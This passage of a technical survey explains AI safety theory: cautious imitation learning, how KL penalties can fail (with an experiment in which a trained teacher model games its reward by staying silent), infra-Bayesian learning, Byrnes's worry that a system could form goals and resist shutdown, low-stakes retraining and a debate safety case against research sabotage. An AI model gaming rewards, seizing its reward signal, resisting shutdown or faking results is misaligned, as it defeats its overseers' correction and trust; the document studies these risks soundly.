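4. Choose an action with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the mentor to act.

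Suppose three models of a doctor have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The imitator keeps the first two and drops the third, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. The first model gives low, medium and high doses probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%, and the second gives them 30%, 70% and 0%. The imitator therefore chooses low with probability 20% and medium with probability 70%, and asks the doctor in the remaining 10% of cases. It never chooses a high dose on its own, because a doctor who fits the second model never would.

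As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely than the mentor to choose an action itself. If it queries the mentor with probability θ, the total probability of any action, including when the mentor chooses it, is at most 1 + θ times the mentor's own probability of taking it. Since θ is at most 1, a mistake that the doctor makes once in a million decisions happens at most twice in a million.

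### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the true model, A the number of actions and θ_t the probability of a query at step t. Cohen and colleagues prove that

- with probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator keeps the true model forever;
- the expected value of θ_1³ + θ_2³ + …, over infinitely many steps, is at most A(24/w + 12)/α³.

Because the sum is finite, the probability of a query goes to zero, but the queries may never stop. For example, θ_t = 1/√t would satisfy a bound of this kind and lead to about 2√T queries in T steps.

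A further theorem concerns events that would be unlikely if the mentor always acted. It assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. If an event has probability zero under the mentor, it also has probability zero under the imitator, provided that the imitator keeps the true model. If it has a small probability p under the mentor, its probability under the imitator goes to zero as p does, but very slowly. For very small p, the bound after t steps is roughly

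t² · s / (ln(1/p))³,

where s is the upper limit on the sum of cubes. The bound is loose partly because the factors of 1 + θ_t multiply from step to step.

### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the imitator with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of the agent. A client leaves if some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times as well as the client's own preferences do.

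With α = 10^(−14), the imitator queried the travel agent an average of 487 times per 32,768-step run over 20 runs, and no client left. No client wanted a recommendation on five-eighths of the steps, so the travel agent handled about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps that required a decision.

In one run, the imitator was still cautious after 1,000 steps. The models it kept gave one combination of features probabilities ranging from 11% to 44% for the second client, so the imitator used 11%.

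The theorems guarantee far less than this. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10^50, but the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768 anyway. The bound on unlikely events is vacuous unless the event's probability under the travel agent is below about 10^(−10^19). The theorems show that imitation without restarts is possible in principle, but the evidence that it can take few queries comes from the simulation.

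### The right model and the cost of finding it

The theorems require the true model of the mentor to be on the list. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computer's model of a person will never match the person exactly. For example, a doctor might change habits after reading new research, while every model on the list assumes fixed habits. The models may then all predict the old habits, in which case the imitator, like Kosoy's learner, won't query its mentor. Cohen and colleagues hope a close approximation would be enough, but they haven't proved it.

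Someone must also choose α without knowing w. The theorems are useful only if α is well below w, so the bound on queries grows roughly as 1/w⁴. Doubling the number of equally likely models halves w and so multiplies the bound by about 16. Starting with a long series of the mentor's decisions can help by raising the weight of the true model before the imitator begins to act.

A longer list is more likely to include the truth but requires more computation. In theory, the list could contain every computer program that predicts actions, with more weight on shorter programs, but no computer could update all the weights. The travel agency example is easy to compute because its twelve probabilities are independent, so the program can track each one separately.

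Two later methods also act only where several models agree, and need less computation. The imitator in *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) learns from records of a mentor's states and actions in one environment, and from only the states the mentor visits in a new one. It follows one policy that fits the records and stops as soon as a small set of other policies that also fit them disagrees. For a class of 2^100 deterministic policies, the paper's bound implies that about 19 million runs from each environment would be enough, with probability 99.9%, for the imitator to stop less than 10% of the time in the old environment and to keep its regret before stopping in the new one below 10% of the largest possible loss. Goel and colleagues also prove weaker guarantees for a mentor outside the class. However, the imitator needs a safe way to stop.

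In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) combine k models, at least s of which are safe, without knowing which ones. Their program draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. After R rejections it abstains. The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If that average is one in a million and R is 100, the risk is at most one in 10,000. No model has to match a human exactly, but the safe models must often give similar probabilities to the same output. The researchers warn that even harmless language models may give little probability to the same outputs, in which case the program would usually abstain.

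### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

An imitator performs about as well as its mentor, so developers often use one only as a starting point. They first train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward, with a penalty for departing from the original model, called the *base policy*. The penalty is usually the KL divergence,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/β(a)),

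where π is the new policy, β is the base policy and the sum is over actions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The hope is that a policy close to an imitation of humans will also be close to the humans. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that this can fail.

One reason is that KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose a doctor never gives a particular fatal dose, but an imitator is unsure and assigns it a probability of 0.1%. KL(doctor‖imitator) is only 0.001, so the imitator is excellent by the usual measure. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has KL(agent‖imitator) = 0, but KL(agent‖doctor) is infinite because the agent sometimes does what the doctor never would. Even for an agent that always gives the fatal dose, KL(agent‖imitator) is only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

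Their main theorem shows that an ideal Bayesian imitator leaves many such openings. This imitator considers every computer program that could be predicting the human's actions, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program that models the human, and an event that has never happened.
2. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and afterwards predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
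3. The variant needs some number of extra bits, Δ, to describe the event, the reward and a search for good actions. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's.
4. The human's past behaviour cannot lower this ratio, because the two programs have made identical predictions so far.

An agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue reward almost perfectly, and the KL divergence stays at most about Δ bits however long it continues. Δ is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe. This matters if getting near-maximal reward requires doing something harmful, such as seizing control of the reward signal.

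More human data hardly helps because, although it makes some events familiar, new ones keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They also show that total variation distance, another common measure, is a worse choice. Even if the base policy were a perfect copy of the human, a limit on that distance would let the agent raise the probability of only the reward-maximising actions.

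### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The base policy was the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B, which also wrote the student's lines. The teacher received a higher reward when another program rated the student's replies as more positive in tone. They ended each conversation at 256 tokens and limited the teacher's total KL divergence from the base policy to 10 or 20 nats.

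With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the start of this pattern, because an ordinary language model that has seen several empty lines predicts more of them. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. Making conversations longer without raising the limit did not make the teacher behave more normally, so a small divergence per token can be misleading.

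With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always produce a behaviour that the base policy would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the trained teacher probably differed more from real people than from the base policy that models them. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, picked the base policy's conversations over the 10-nat teacher's 84.7% of the time, and over the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time.

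The experiment supports part of the theory, because the agent found a simple behaviour that the base policy had not ruled out and could continue it with little further divergence from that policy. But Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and an experiment with one reward function cannot show that high-reward strategies are simple in general.

### A cautious base policy

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the cautious one from 2022. Call its probabilities ν and the human's μ. As long as the true model is among those kept, ν(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

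KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖μ).

An agent within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the human, so it will never take an action that the human would never take.

This protection is weaker for things humans do rarely. If a doctor gives a fatal dose by mistake once in a million decisions, an agent can give it deliberately using 13.8 nats of its budget, even if its base policy is a perfect copy of the doctor. The budget must be small enough to rule this out, which also limits how far the agent can improve on the doctor.

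The agent must sometimes ask for help, because there may be no policy close enough to the cautious imitator. Nobody has found a practical way to compute that imitator for a large model. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe could occur, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

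In 2024 they wrote that all leading language models used KL penalties. That may no longer be true, since *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects leave the penalty out. Whether the penalty helps depends on the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary learned reward. With a reward model trained to give low scores under uncertainty, policies did better without the penalty, even though they moved far from the base policy.

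Even starting from a safe base policy does not remove the trade-off. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested penalties for departing from a known safe policy, using KL divergence and one other measure. Often, any penalty strong enough to stop the agent from exploiting its reward also blocked real improvements. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. The penalty limits how much a policy changes, but it does not depend on which answers are correct, so it cannot direct the change towards them.

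## Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and worlds the learner cannot model

Kosoy's delegating learner and the cautious imitator of Cohen and colleagues both need a list of hypotheses that includes the exact truth. Much of Kosoy's later research concerns what a learner can guarantee without such a list.

Kosoy leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) and is a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel. Her programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, aims for a general mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that build models of the world and use them to plan towards goals.

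### What the agenda wants regret bounds for

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an agent has learned a fact if its behaviour is optimal given that fact. A regret bound over a class of environments therefore shows which facts an agent can learn and how long it needs. If a plan relies on an AI system working out what people value, a bound that stays vacuous for billions of steps, as the UCRL2 bound can, gives no assurance that the system will learn those values in time.

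A regret bound can also serve as a precise definition of alignment. The system's designers choose a measure of what the user wants, and the bound limits how far the system falls short by that measure.

Kosoy compares the proofs she wants to those in cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure gives people a definite set of assumptions to check, though it doesn't stop someone from using their birthday as a password. Without a proof, the case for a design is a series of plausible steps, any of which could be wrong or hide an assumption. Checking the assumptions about an AI system might require knowledge of physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology.

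### Why Bayes-optimality is not enough

A Bayes-optimal agent earns the highest possible expected reward under its prior, but this doesn't show that it can learn. In the example of the two drugs, suppose a program gives each world a probability of one half. Choosing a drug at random is then Bayes-optimal, but its expected regret is at least T/2 in both worlds. If we merge the two worlds into a single hypothesis under which a coin toss decides which drug is harmful, the same program has zero regret, because no policy can do better under that hypothesis. The program is Bayes-optimal under either description, so we can see that it failed to learn which drug was safe only by measuring its regret in each world separately.

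Kosoy also takes human evolution as a hint that intelligent agents have some guarantee that holds across very different environments. Natural selection favoured people who could gather berries and run away from lions, yet their descendants can write code and design rockets. Good average performance across ancestral environments would not explain this.

### Regret by the user's own beliefs

Even a strong guarantee is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. Kosoy has proposed judging regret by the user's beliefs and preferences instead of a reward that a programmer wrote. In the simplest case, the user's beliefs are a probability distribution μ and their preferences are a utility function U. Then

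subjective regret = max over π of E_μ[U under π] − E_μ[U under the system's policy].

The system doesn't know μ or U at the start and has to learn about them, for instance by asking questions. If its regret is low, it does nearly as well as any policy could, judged by the user's own beliefs and values. For example, if the user is a doctor who believes a new drug is dangerous, giving the drug counts as a loss even if it is harmless.

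People also change their minds in ways that don't follow Bayes' rule. Kosoy therefore treats the user at each moment as a separate player in a game, with the beliefs and preferences of that moment, and adds up the regret as each player would judge it. Users can also be unsure of their own preferences, and a policy with no regret would help them find out what they want but avoid changing it.

Kosoy pointed out a serious weakness in this proposal. The bound assumes that the system can model the user's beliefs accurately, and it guarantees nothing if they are too complex. A system might then learn enough about people to exploit some regularities in their behaviour, and so be able to cause a catastrophe, without learning enough to recognise what they would object to.

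Her remedy is a second requirement, which should hold even when the system cannot model the user. It compares the learning system with a trusted baseline policy. Let S be any event that the system can observe, such as the arrival of a better AI system. Imagine one run that follows the baseline until S and another that follows the learning system until S, with both then switching to the policy that is best by the user's beliefs. The *S-dangerousness* of the system is

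E[U with the baseline until S] − E[U with the learning system until S].

If this is never much above zero, running the system leaves the user at least about as well off as not running it. The switch at S is meant to catch systems that do no immediate harm but destroy opportunities that a better system could have used later. Briefly delaying a shutdown might add little dangerousness, but doing permanent damage to prevent one would add a lot.

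Kosoy thinks such a bound may be achievable, because a system can test how well it predicts the user's answers to randomly chosen questions and fall back on the baseline if it predicts poorly. One reason for doubt, she says, is that a system can become confident about how someone will answer a question but can't be sure they would keep that answer after hearing a counterargument.

### Why the truth is rarely on the list

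A user too complex to model is one case of nonrealizability. A learner can normally use only hypotheses that it can simulate with little computation, but even a crude model of a room with 100 objects, each in one of ten states, has 10^100 states.

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, argues that no agent can hold a hypothesis that takes more computation to run than the agent itself does, so it can't have a perfect model of a world that includes its own computer.

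Other agents create a further difficulty. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, consider two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a class H. A strategy with low regret against everything in H may itself lie outside H. If Alice's strategy is in H, Bob's must then be outside it, so Alice faces an opponent she treated as impossible. Theorists have made some progress using *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs with access to the same device. However, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that every agent must use the same oracle, as if one designer had coordinated them.

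A learner whose hypotheses are all false may still do well. Gelb's example is a program that predicts coin flips by assuming that the coin has a fixed, unknown bias. After n flips with k heads, it gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips alternate between heads and tails, its estimate settles near 1/2, the best approximation available to it.

But suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 1,023 flips, 682 of them tails, the program gives tails a probability of about 67%. The next 1,024 flips are all heads, and it favours tails for the first 341 of them. It also starts every later run by favouring the wrong side, so it never settles on a good approximation.

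A reader of Gelb's essay objected that a learner need not be able to simulate its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns the size of either the largest group in which every pair is connected or the largest group in which no pair is. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks. But the learner can identify the function by asking for its value on one network of n points in which every pair is connected, because the answer is n for the first function and 1 for the second. Someone replying in the same discussion conceded the point but called such cases contrived, and argued that a hypothesis class that people can specify and a learner can learn is extremely unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe.

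For prediction problems, agnostic guarantees offer a way to manage without the truth. The counterpart for agents that act is a bound of the form

regret ≤ (a sublinear term) + T × (a multiple of the distance from the truth to the nearest hypothesis).

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) object that such results usually need a hypothesis that is approximately right in every state. Realistic approximations often fail outside some region. A traffic model might be accurate on ordinary days but useless during a flood.

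### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, a framework that allows a hypothesis to leave part of the world undescribed. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over outcomes for each action, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can give a *credal set*, a closed, convex set of distributions. A set is convex if any weighted average of two members is also a member.

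The environment can follow any distribution in the set, and can switch to another at each step in response to what the learner has done. The learner judges each action by the distribution in the set that gives it the lowest expected reward. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot, where fixed probabilities describe fairly well the robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but the behaviour of the people around it may fit only a range of possibilities.

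A betting example from Gelb shows how this changes decisions. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no. An agent called Omega picks one to ask. A player who bets correctly wins $1.10, and one who bets wrongly loses $1.

Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his choice of answer can't affect the truth, and calculates that betting will earn him 5 cents on average. But Omega can predict both the true answers and Bob's, so it asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. He has a 25% chance of being right on both questions, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega picks the question. Every way of betting loses money in the worst case, so she declines to bet.

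### A bandit with ranges instead of probabilities

In the simplest *bandit* problems, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, and its choices have no lasting effects. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a bandit with two arms. Each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of a 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. An unknown process, possibly a hostile one, sets new probabilities within these ranges at every step. The worst-case probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, so the infra-Bayesian agent always picks arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step.

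With a single hypothesis there is nothing to learn. Call this one h₁, and add another, h₂, under which arm 1 always pays with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 and arm 2 is as before. Let v_h(x) be the lowest expected reward of arm x under hypothesis h, and let V_h be the highest v_h(x) of any arm. Here V is 0.4 under h₁ and 0.6 under h₂. If h* is true, the regret over T steps is

R_T = T · V_h* − E[total reward].

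The comparator is the best policy for someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the environment will do within it. A learner could start with arm 1 and switch permanently to arm 2 if arm 1's average falls too far below 0.6 to be bad luck. If h₂ is true, the learner will probably never switch, and over 10,000 steps it will earn about 6,000 or more. If only h₁ is true and arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.3 from the start, about 100 steps are usually enough to rule out h₂, with a regret of about 100 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 10. If arm 1 gives high rewards at first and lower ones later, the early rewards make up for the later losses.

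More than one hypothesis can be true. If arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.65 in every round and arm 2 with probability 0.5, the environment fits both h₁ and h₂. A learner with low regret under every true hypothesis must earn nearly the highest value that any of those hypotheses guarantees, which is 0.6 here. Adding more specific hypotheses to the class can therefore raise the reward that the bound guarantees, though it also gives the learner more to learn.

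This kind of regret leaves out some large losses. Suppose h₁ is the only hypothesis, and arm 1 pays with probability 0.7 at every step while arm 2 pays with probability 0.4. Aryal and colleagues' agent still picks arm 2 forever and has zero regret, although it earns 0.3 less per step on average than it would from arm 1. They consider this correct because a hostile process could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent chose it. Appel and Kosoy give a practical reason not to compare the learner with the best action in hindsight. In some environments with states, regret measured that way must grow exponentially with episode length.

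The hypothesis class must still contain a true hypothesis, but a partial description is much more likely to be true than a complete one. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but with rewards between 0 and 1 it guarantees a value of 0, so low regret under it doesn't ensure any reward.

The definition of regret also assumes no traps between rounds. A true hypothesis allows the same ranges in the next round whatever has happened so far, so no mistake can permanently lower V.

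### Regret bounds for partial hypotheses

The algorithm that Appel and Kosoy use to learn which hypotheses fit the data works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has an imaginary bettor with some money. In each round, the algorithm chooses a forecast that keeps the bettors' total expected wealth from growing. The bettor for a true hypothesis profits on average if the forecast lies outside its credal set, and it can't win more than all the money there is. So for |H| hypotheses, with probability at least 1 − δ,

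total squared distance from the forecasts to the true credal set ≤ ln(2|H|/δ).

The distance is the Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 (for identical distributions) to 1. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.001, the limit is about 14.5 for any number of rounds.

A forecast can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the hypothesis is that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, the forecast is 0.9 and the actual average is 0.8. Both numbers fit the hypothesis, but the learner receives less reward than predicted. Another bettor, a pessimist, profits when forecasts overstate the reward, which limits this error too.

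When choosing actions, the algorithm needs to do well under hypotheses that are hard to tell apart from the current forecast, because it will get little evidence against them. If a hypothesis predicts something clearly different from the forecast, the results will help to rule it out. Whether a learner can achieve sublinear regret depends largely on how well it can balance performing well with ruling out hypotheses as the forecasts improve.

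For environments with S states and A actions that restart after H steps, the regret bound over T episodes is of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Rewards are scaled so that the guaranteed value of an episode is at most 1. With 20 states, 10 actions and 30 steps, and ignoring constants too, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 per episode after about 7 billion episodes.

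Appel and Kosoy did not try to make their algorithm fast. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which a learner runs in polynomial time and has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. In this case, arms and outcomes are points in high-dimensional balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. The equations usually don't fully determine the average outcome, and an adversary can choose any value that satisfies them.

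The learner keeps a region, shaped like a stretched ball, that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it has found possible so far. It then works as follows:

1. Score each arm by its worst possible outcome, with a penalty that makes outcomes far outside the region count for less.
2. Play the arm with the best score repeatedly, and track the average outcome.
3. When there is enough evidence that this average lies outside the region, enlarge the region to include it and return to step 1.

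The region grows only about log T times. If λ sets the size of the penalty, the regret is roughly λ log T + T/λ, and choosing λ = √T gives the bound. The learner may never discover everything the adversary could do, but outcomes that never occur do not add to its regret. A simpler version, which waits for a fixed number of steps before updating the region, has regret of order T^(2/3). Kosoy and Pathak report that the AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to √T.

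Small extensions of this case are NP-hard, such as letting the outcomes form a simplex (the many-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is computationally hard.

### Predictions that allow several answers

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, applies a similar idea to prediction. One example is using physics to predict a car's movement without assuming anything about the driver. The driver may brake or accelerate, but even at full throttle the car can gain only so much speed in a second. The Conference on Learning Theory's *Conference Program* lists a talk on this work for 30 June 2026.

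Each hypothesis h therefore gives a set of possible labels h(x) for every input x, and the learner also predicts a set, α. If y is the label that occurs and h* is the true hypothesis, the prediction is correct when

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

The learner makes a mistake if it leaves out the label that occurs or includes one that h* rules out. It can't always tell when it has included too much, because it sees only the label that occurred. Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over N rounds is either constant, of order √N, or of order N, depending on the hypothesis class.

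Hypotheses that leave some answers open can make learning much slower. A learner choosing among 1,024 ordinary hypotheses can guarantee at most ten mistakes, because each mistake can eliminate half of those that remain. Kosoy constructs a class of 1,024 ambiguous hypotheses for which the best possible guarantee is 1,023 mistakes. These theorems also assume that one hypothesis in the class is true.

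### Infra-Bayesian agents in experiments

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for small problems without states. They tested it on a bandit in which one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better-looking arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world and instead prepares for the worst case.

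| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, its caution led to a median regret of 39.6. Each choice of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so it chose that arm about 99 times in the median run. The figures imply runs of about 100 steps, so it hardly ever used the better arm.

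Another test used *Newcomb's problem*, in which the environment depends on a prediction of the agent's behaviour. A transparent box contains $1. An opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α dollars on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The infra-Bayesian agent chose correctly at every accuracy tested, but it knew the rules and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test did not involve learning.

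### Byrnes's objections and Kosoy's replies

Kosoy starts from *desiderata*, properties that would make a system safe, and then looks for algorithms that provably have them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, admires the work but doubts that this approach will deal with the hardest problems.

One of Kosoy's proposals illustrates the disagreement. It requires that a system be no more likely to fail at a task than the person it is helping, who regularly estimates their chances of success and failure. Suppose the person has at most a 1% chance of causing a disaster in the next hour. The system could draw five samples from its prediction of what they would do and follow the one it expects to leave them most optimistic about the task. This raises the risk of disaster to at most 5%, so the system takes over only if the expected benefit outweighs the added risk.

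Byrnes accepts that this would be safe if the system's predictions were accurate enough, but he is concerned about how a system could become that accurate. If the person is about to write down a new research idea, the system can predict how well it will work only by coming up with the same idea and thinking through its consequences. Byrnes argues that the system would have to search for useful thoughts, as a reinforcement learner searches for rewarding actions, and that updating the probabilities of a list of hypotheses would not be enough. Such a search could give the system goals of its own and a reason to stop people from switching it off.

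A proof based on regret would rule this out indirectly, because taking control of the off switch would lead to a poor score and the bound excludes poor scores. Byrnes suspects that such an argument obscures the hard part. If an algorithm is prone to developing its own goals, nobody will be able to prove a good regret bound for it without first solving that problem, and the proof would have to cover it explicitly, which existing regret proofs never do.

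Byrnes's essay attributed to Kosoy the view that the ideal Bayesian agent is a benchmark for judging other algorithms. In the discussion of the essay, she made the stronger claim that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit, relative to some natural prior. She thinks this is true of deep reinforcement learning too, although nobody yet knows the right prior or how fast the regret vanishes. If she is right, a system that searches for thoughts would also satisfy some regret bound. But a bound that holds only in the limit allows serious harm before then, so it would not answer Byrnes's concern about what the search might do along the way.

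*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* includes a research direction that comes closer to the process Byrnes describes. In it, a *metacognitive* agent can run programs it chooses, learn from their outputs and use what it learns to improve its own learning. The proposal assumes that running most programs has no irreversible harmful side effects. Byrnes's argument casts doubt on this, since he expects the search for new ideas to be dangerous in itself.

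Kosoy and Byrnes agree that a proof about a system's intended outputs doesn't cover everything it might do. A program could exploit a fault in its operating system to send messages over the internet, for example. Kosoy has suggested running the program on encrypted data that it cannot decrypt, but current methods for this are extremely slow.

### What value learning still requires

The regret bounds for partial hypotheses assume that the learner can calculate its reward from its action and the outcome it observes. But *value learning* is the problem of working out what people want, and people care about many things that a system can't observe directly. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the number of people with malaria as an example. A system that sees only medical reports could aim to reduce the expected number of cases given those reports. But an expected number is an average over possible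 worlds, so a regret bound for it doesn't guarantee a good result in the actual world.

Two papers give partial results on this problem. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* proves a regret bound for an agent that can't perceive its reward but can estimate it at any time by an experiment, which may itself reduce the reward. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with an advisor eventually obtains most of the achievable value, even if the advisor's behaviour stops being a reliable guide in some states. The theorem requires one of the agent's hypotheses to be true and relies on assumptions about the advisor that the paper describes as unrealistically strong.

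Inferring goals from behaviour is difficult even in principle, because any behaviour is optimal for a goal that rewards exactly that behaviour. Some researchers conclude that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants. Kosoy disagrees. She has proposed a mathematical measure of how strongly a policy is directed towards a goal, and hopes to use it in learning human values.

The existing theorems also rely on different assumptions. Delegative reinforcement learning handles traps but needs a complete and correct hypothesis. The infra-Bayesian bounds allow partial hypotheses but assume that the same guarantees remain available in every round or episode. A learner that had to discover human values in the real world would need to handle traps, partial hypotheses and unobserved rewards at once.

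## Retraining throughout deployment as a safety argument

Developers could keep retraining an AI system and use it only where no single decision can do lasting damage, instead of designing a learner that can cope with traps. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described this *low-stakes* setting in 2021. A situation is low-stakes if people care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The system must also be unable to corrupt its own training quickly or seize resources from people.

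If the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but training on the new inputs corrects it, and by assumption the errors it makes before then do little harm. The main remaining problem is to find a training objective that measures what people want.

### Christiano's bound

Let U_t(y) be the expected total utility if the system gives output y at step t and an aligned model makes every later decision. Let ρ be the most that one output can change U_t, and let k be the number of steps before data from a decision can influence the system. Christiano's goal is a total utility over T steps within order

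ρk√T

of what an aligned model would achieve.

The argument is simplest when k = 1. Let y_t be the system's actual output and y*_t the output of an aligned model in the same situation. If an aligned model takes over after step t, its first output is y*_(t+1), so

U_t(y_t) = U_(t+1)(y*_(t+1)).

The total regret is U_1(y*_1), the utility of aligned decisions throughout, minus U_T(y_T), the utility the system actually achieves. Because of the equation above, the intermediate terms cancel in the sum

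Σ [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)] = U_1(y*_1) − U_T(y_T).

Each difference on the left is at most ρ. If the training objective measured these differences correctly, a no-regret learner could keep their sum to order ρ√T. Gradient descent has such a guarantee for convex losses, and Christiano expects something similar for neural networks, though it usually can't be proved.

This sum attributes all the lasting harm from a decision to that decision. In the earlier example of an overdose on day 1, U_1 is 1,000 for the right treatment and 200.8 for the overdose, so ρ is at least 799.2. The algebra still holds when there are traps, but ρ becomes so large that the bound is vacuous.

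The comparator is an aligned model about as capable as the system, so the comparator can change as the system improves. As with swap regret, the learner competes with a modified version of its own behaviour. Christiano would also accept a single fixed comparator, the most capable aligned model at the end of training. In either case, training must be able to find an aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one.

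### When the bound is informative

Suppose that a coding agent's worst decision costs $100 and that retraining takes effect after 1,000 decisions. Ignoring constants, the bound after a million decisions is $100 million, or $100 per decision. This is vacuous because no decision can cost more than $100. After 100 million decisions, the bound is $1 billion, or $10 per decision.

In general, the bound is vacuous until T exceeds k². For the code-completion tool Cursor Tab, that would take over 4,000 years at its reported rate of requests and updates.

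A learner can do better by treating each batch of k decisions as one round. This gives T/k rounds, each with a loss of at most kρ, so the regret is of order kρ√(T/k) = ρ√(kT). For the coding agent, this is about $32 million after 100 million decisions, or 32 cents per decision. The bound becomes informative once T exceeds k, which takes about two hours for Cursor Tab.

Fast retraining can't make up for a very large ρ. If one decision can do $1 billion of damage, the bound after 100 million decisions is $10 trillion, even with k = 1.

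Christiano points out that even when each decision can do little harm, AI could still cause enormous harm through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. Retraining corrects only the errors that the training objective penalizes.

### A safety case based on debate

A *safety case* is an argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The paper focuses on the risk that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

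The developers train the agent through *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right and a human judge, or a model that simulates one, decides who wins. The debaters narrow the dispute to one small point, which should be easier to judge than the whole answer. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing its policy.
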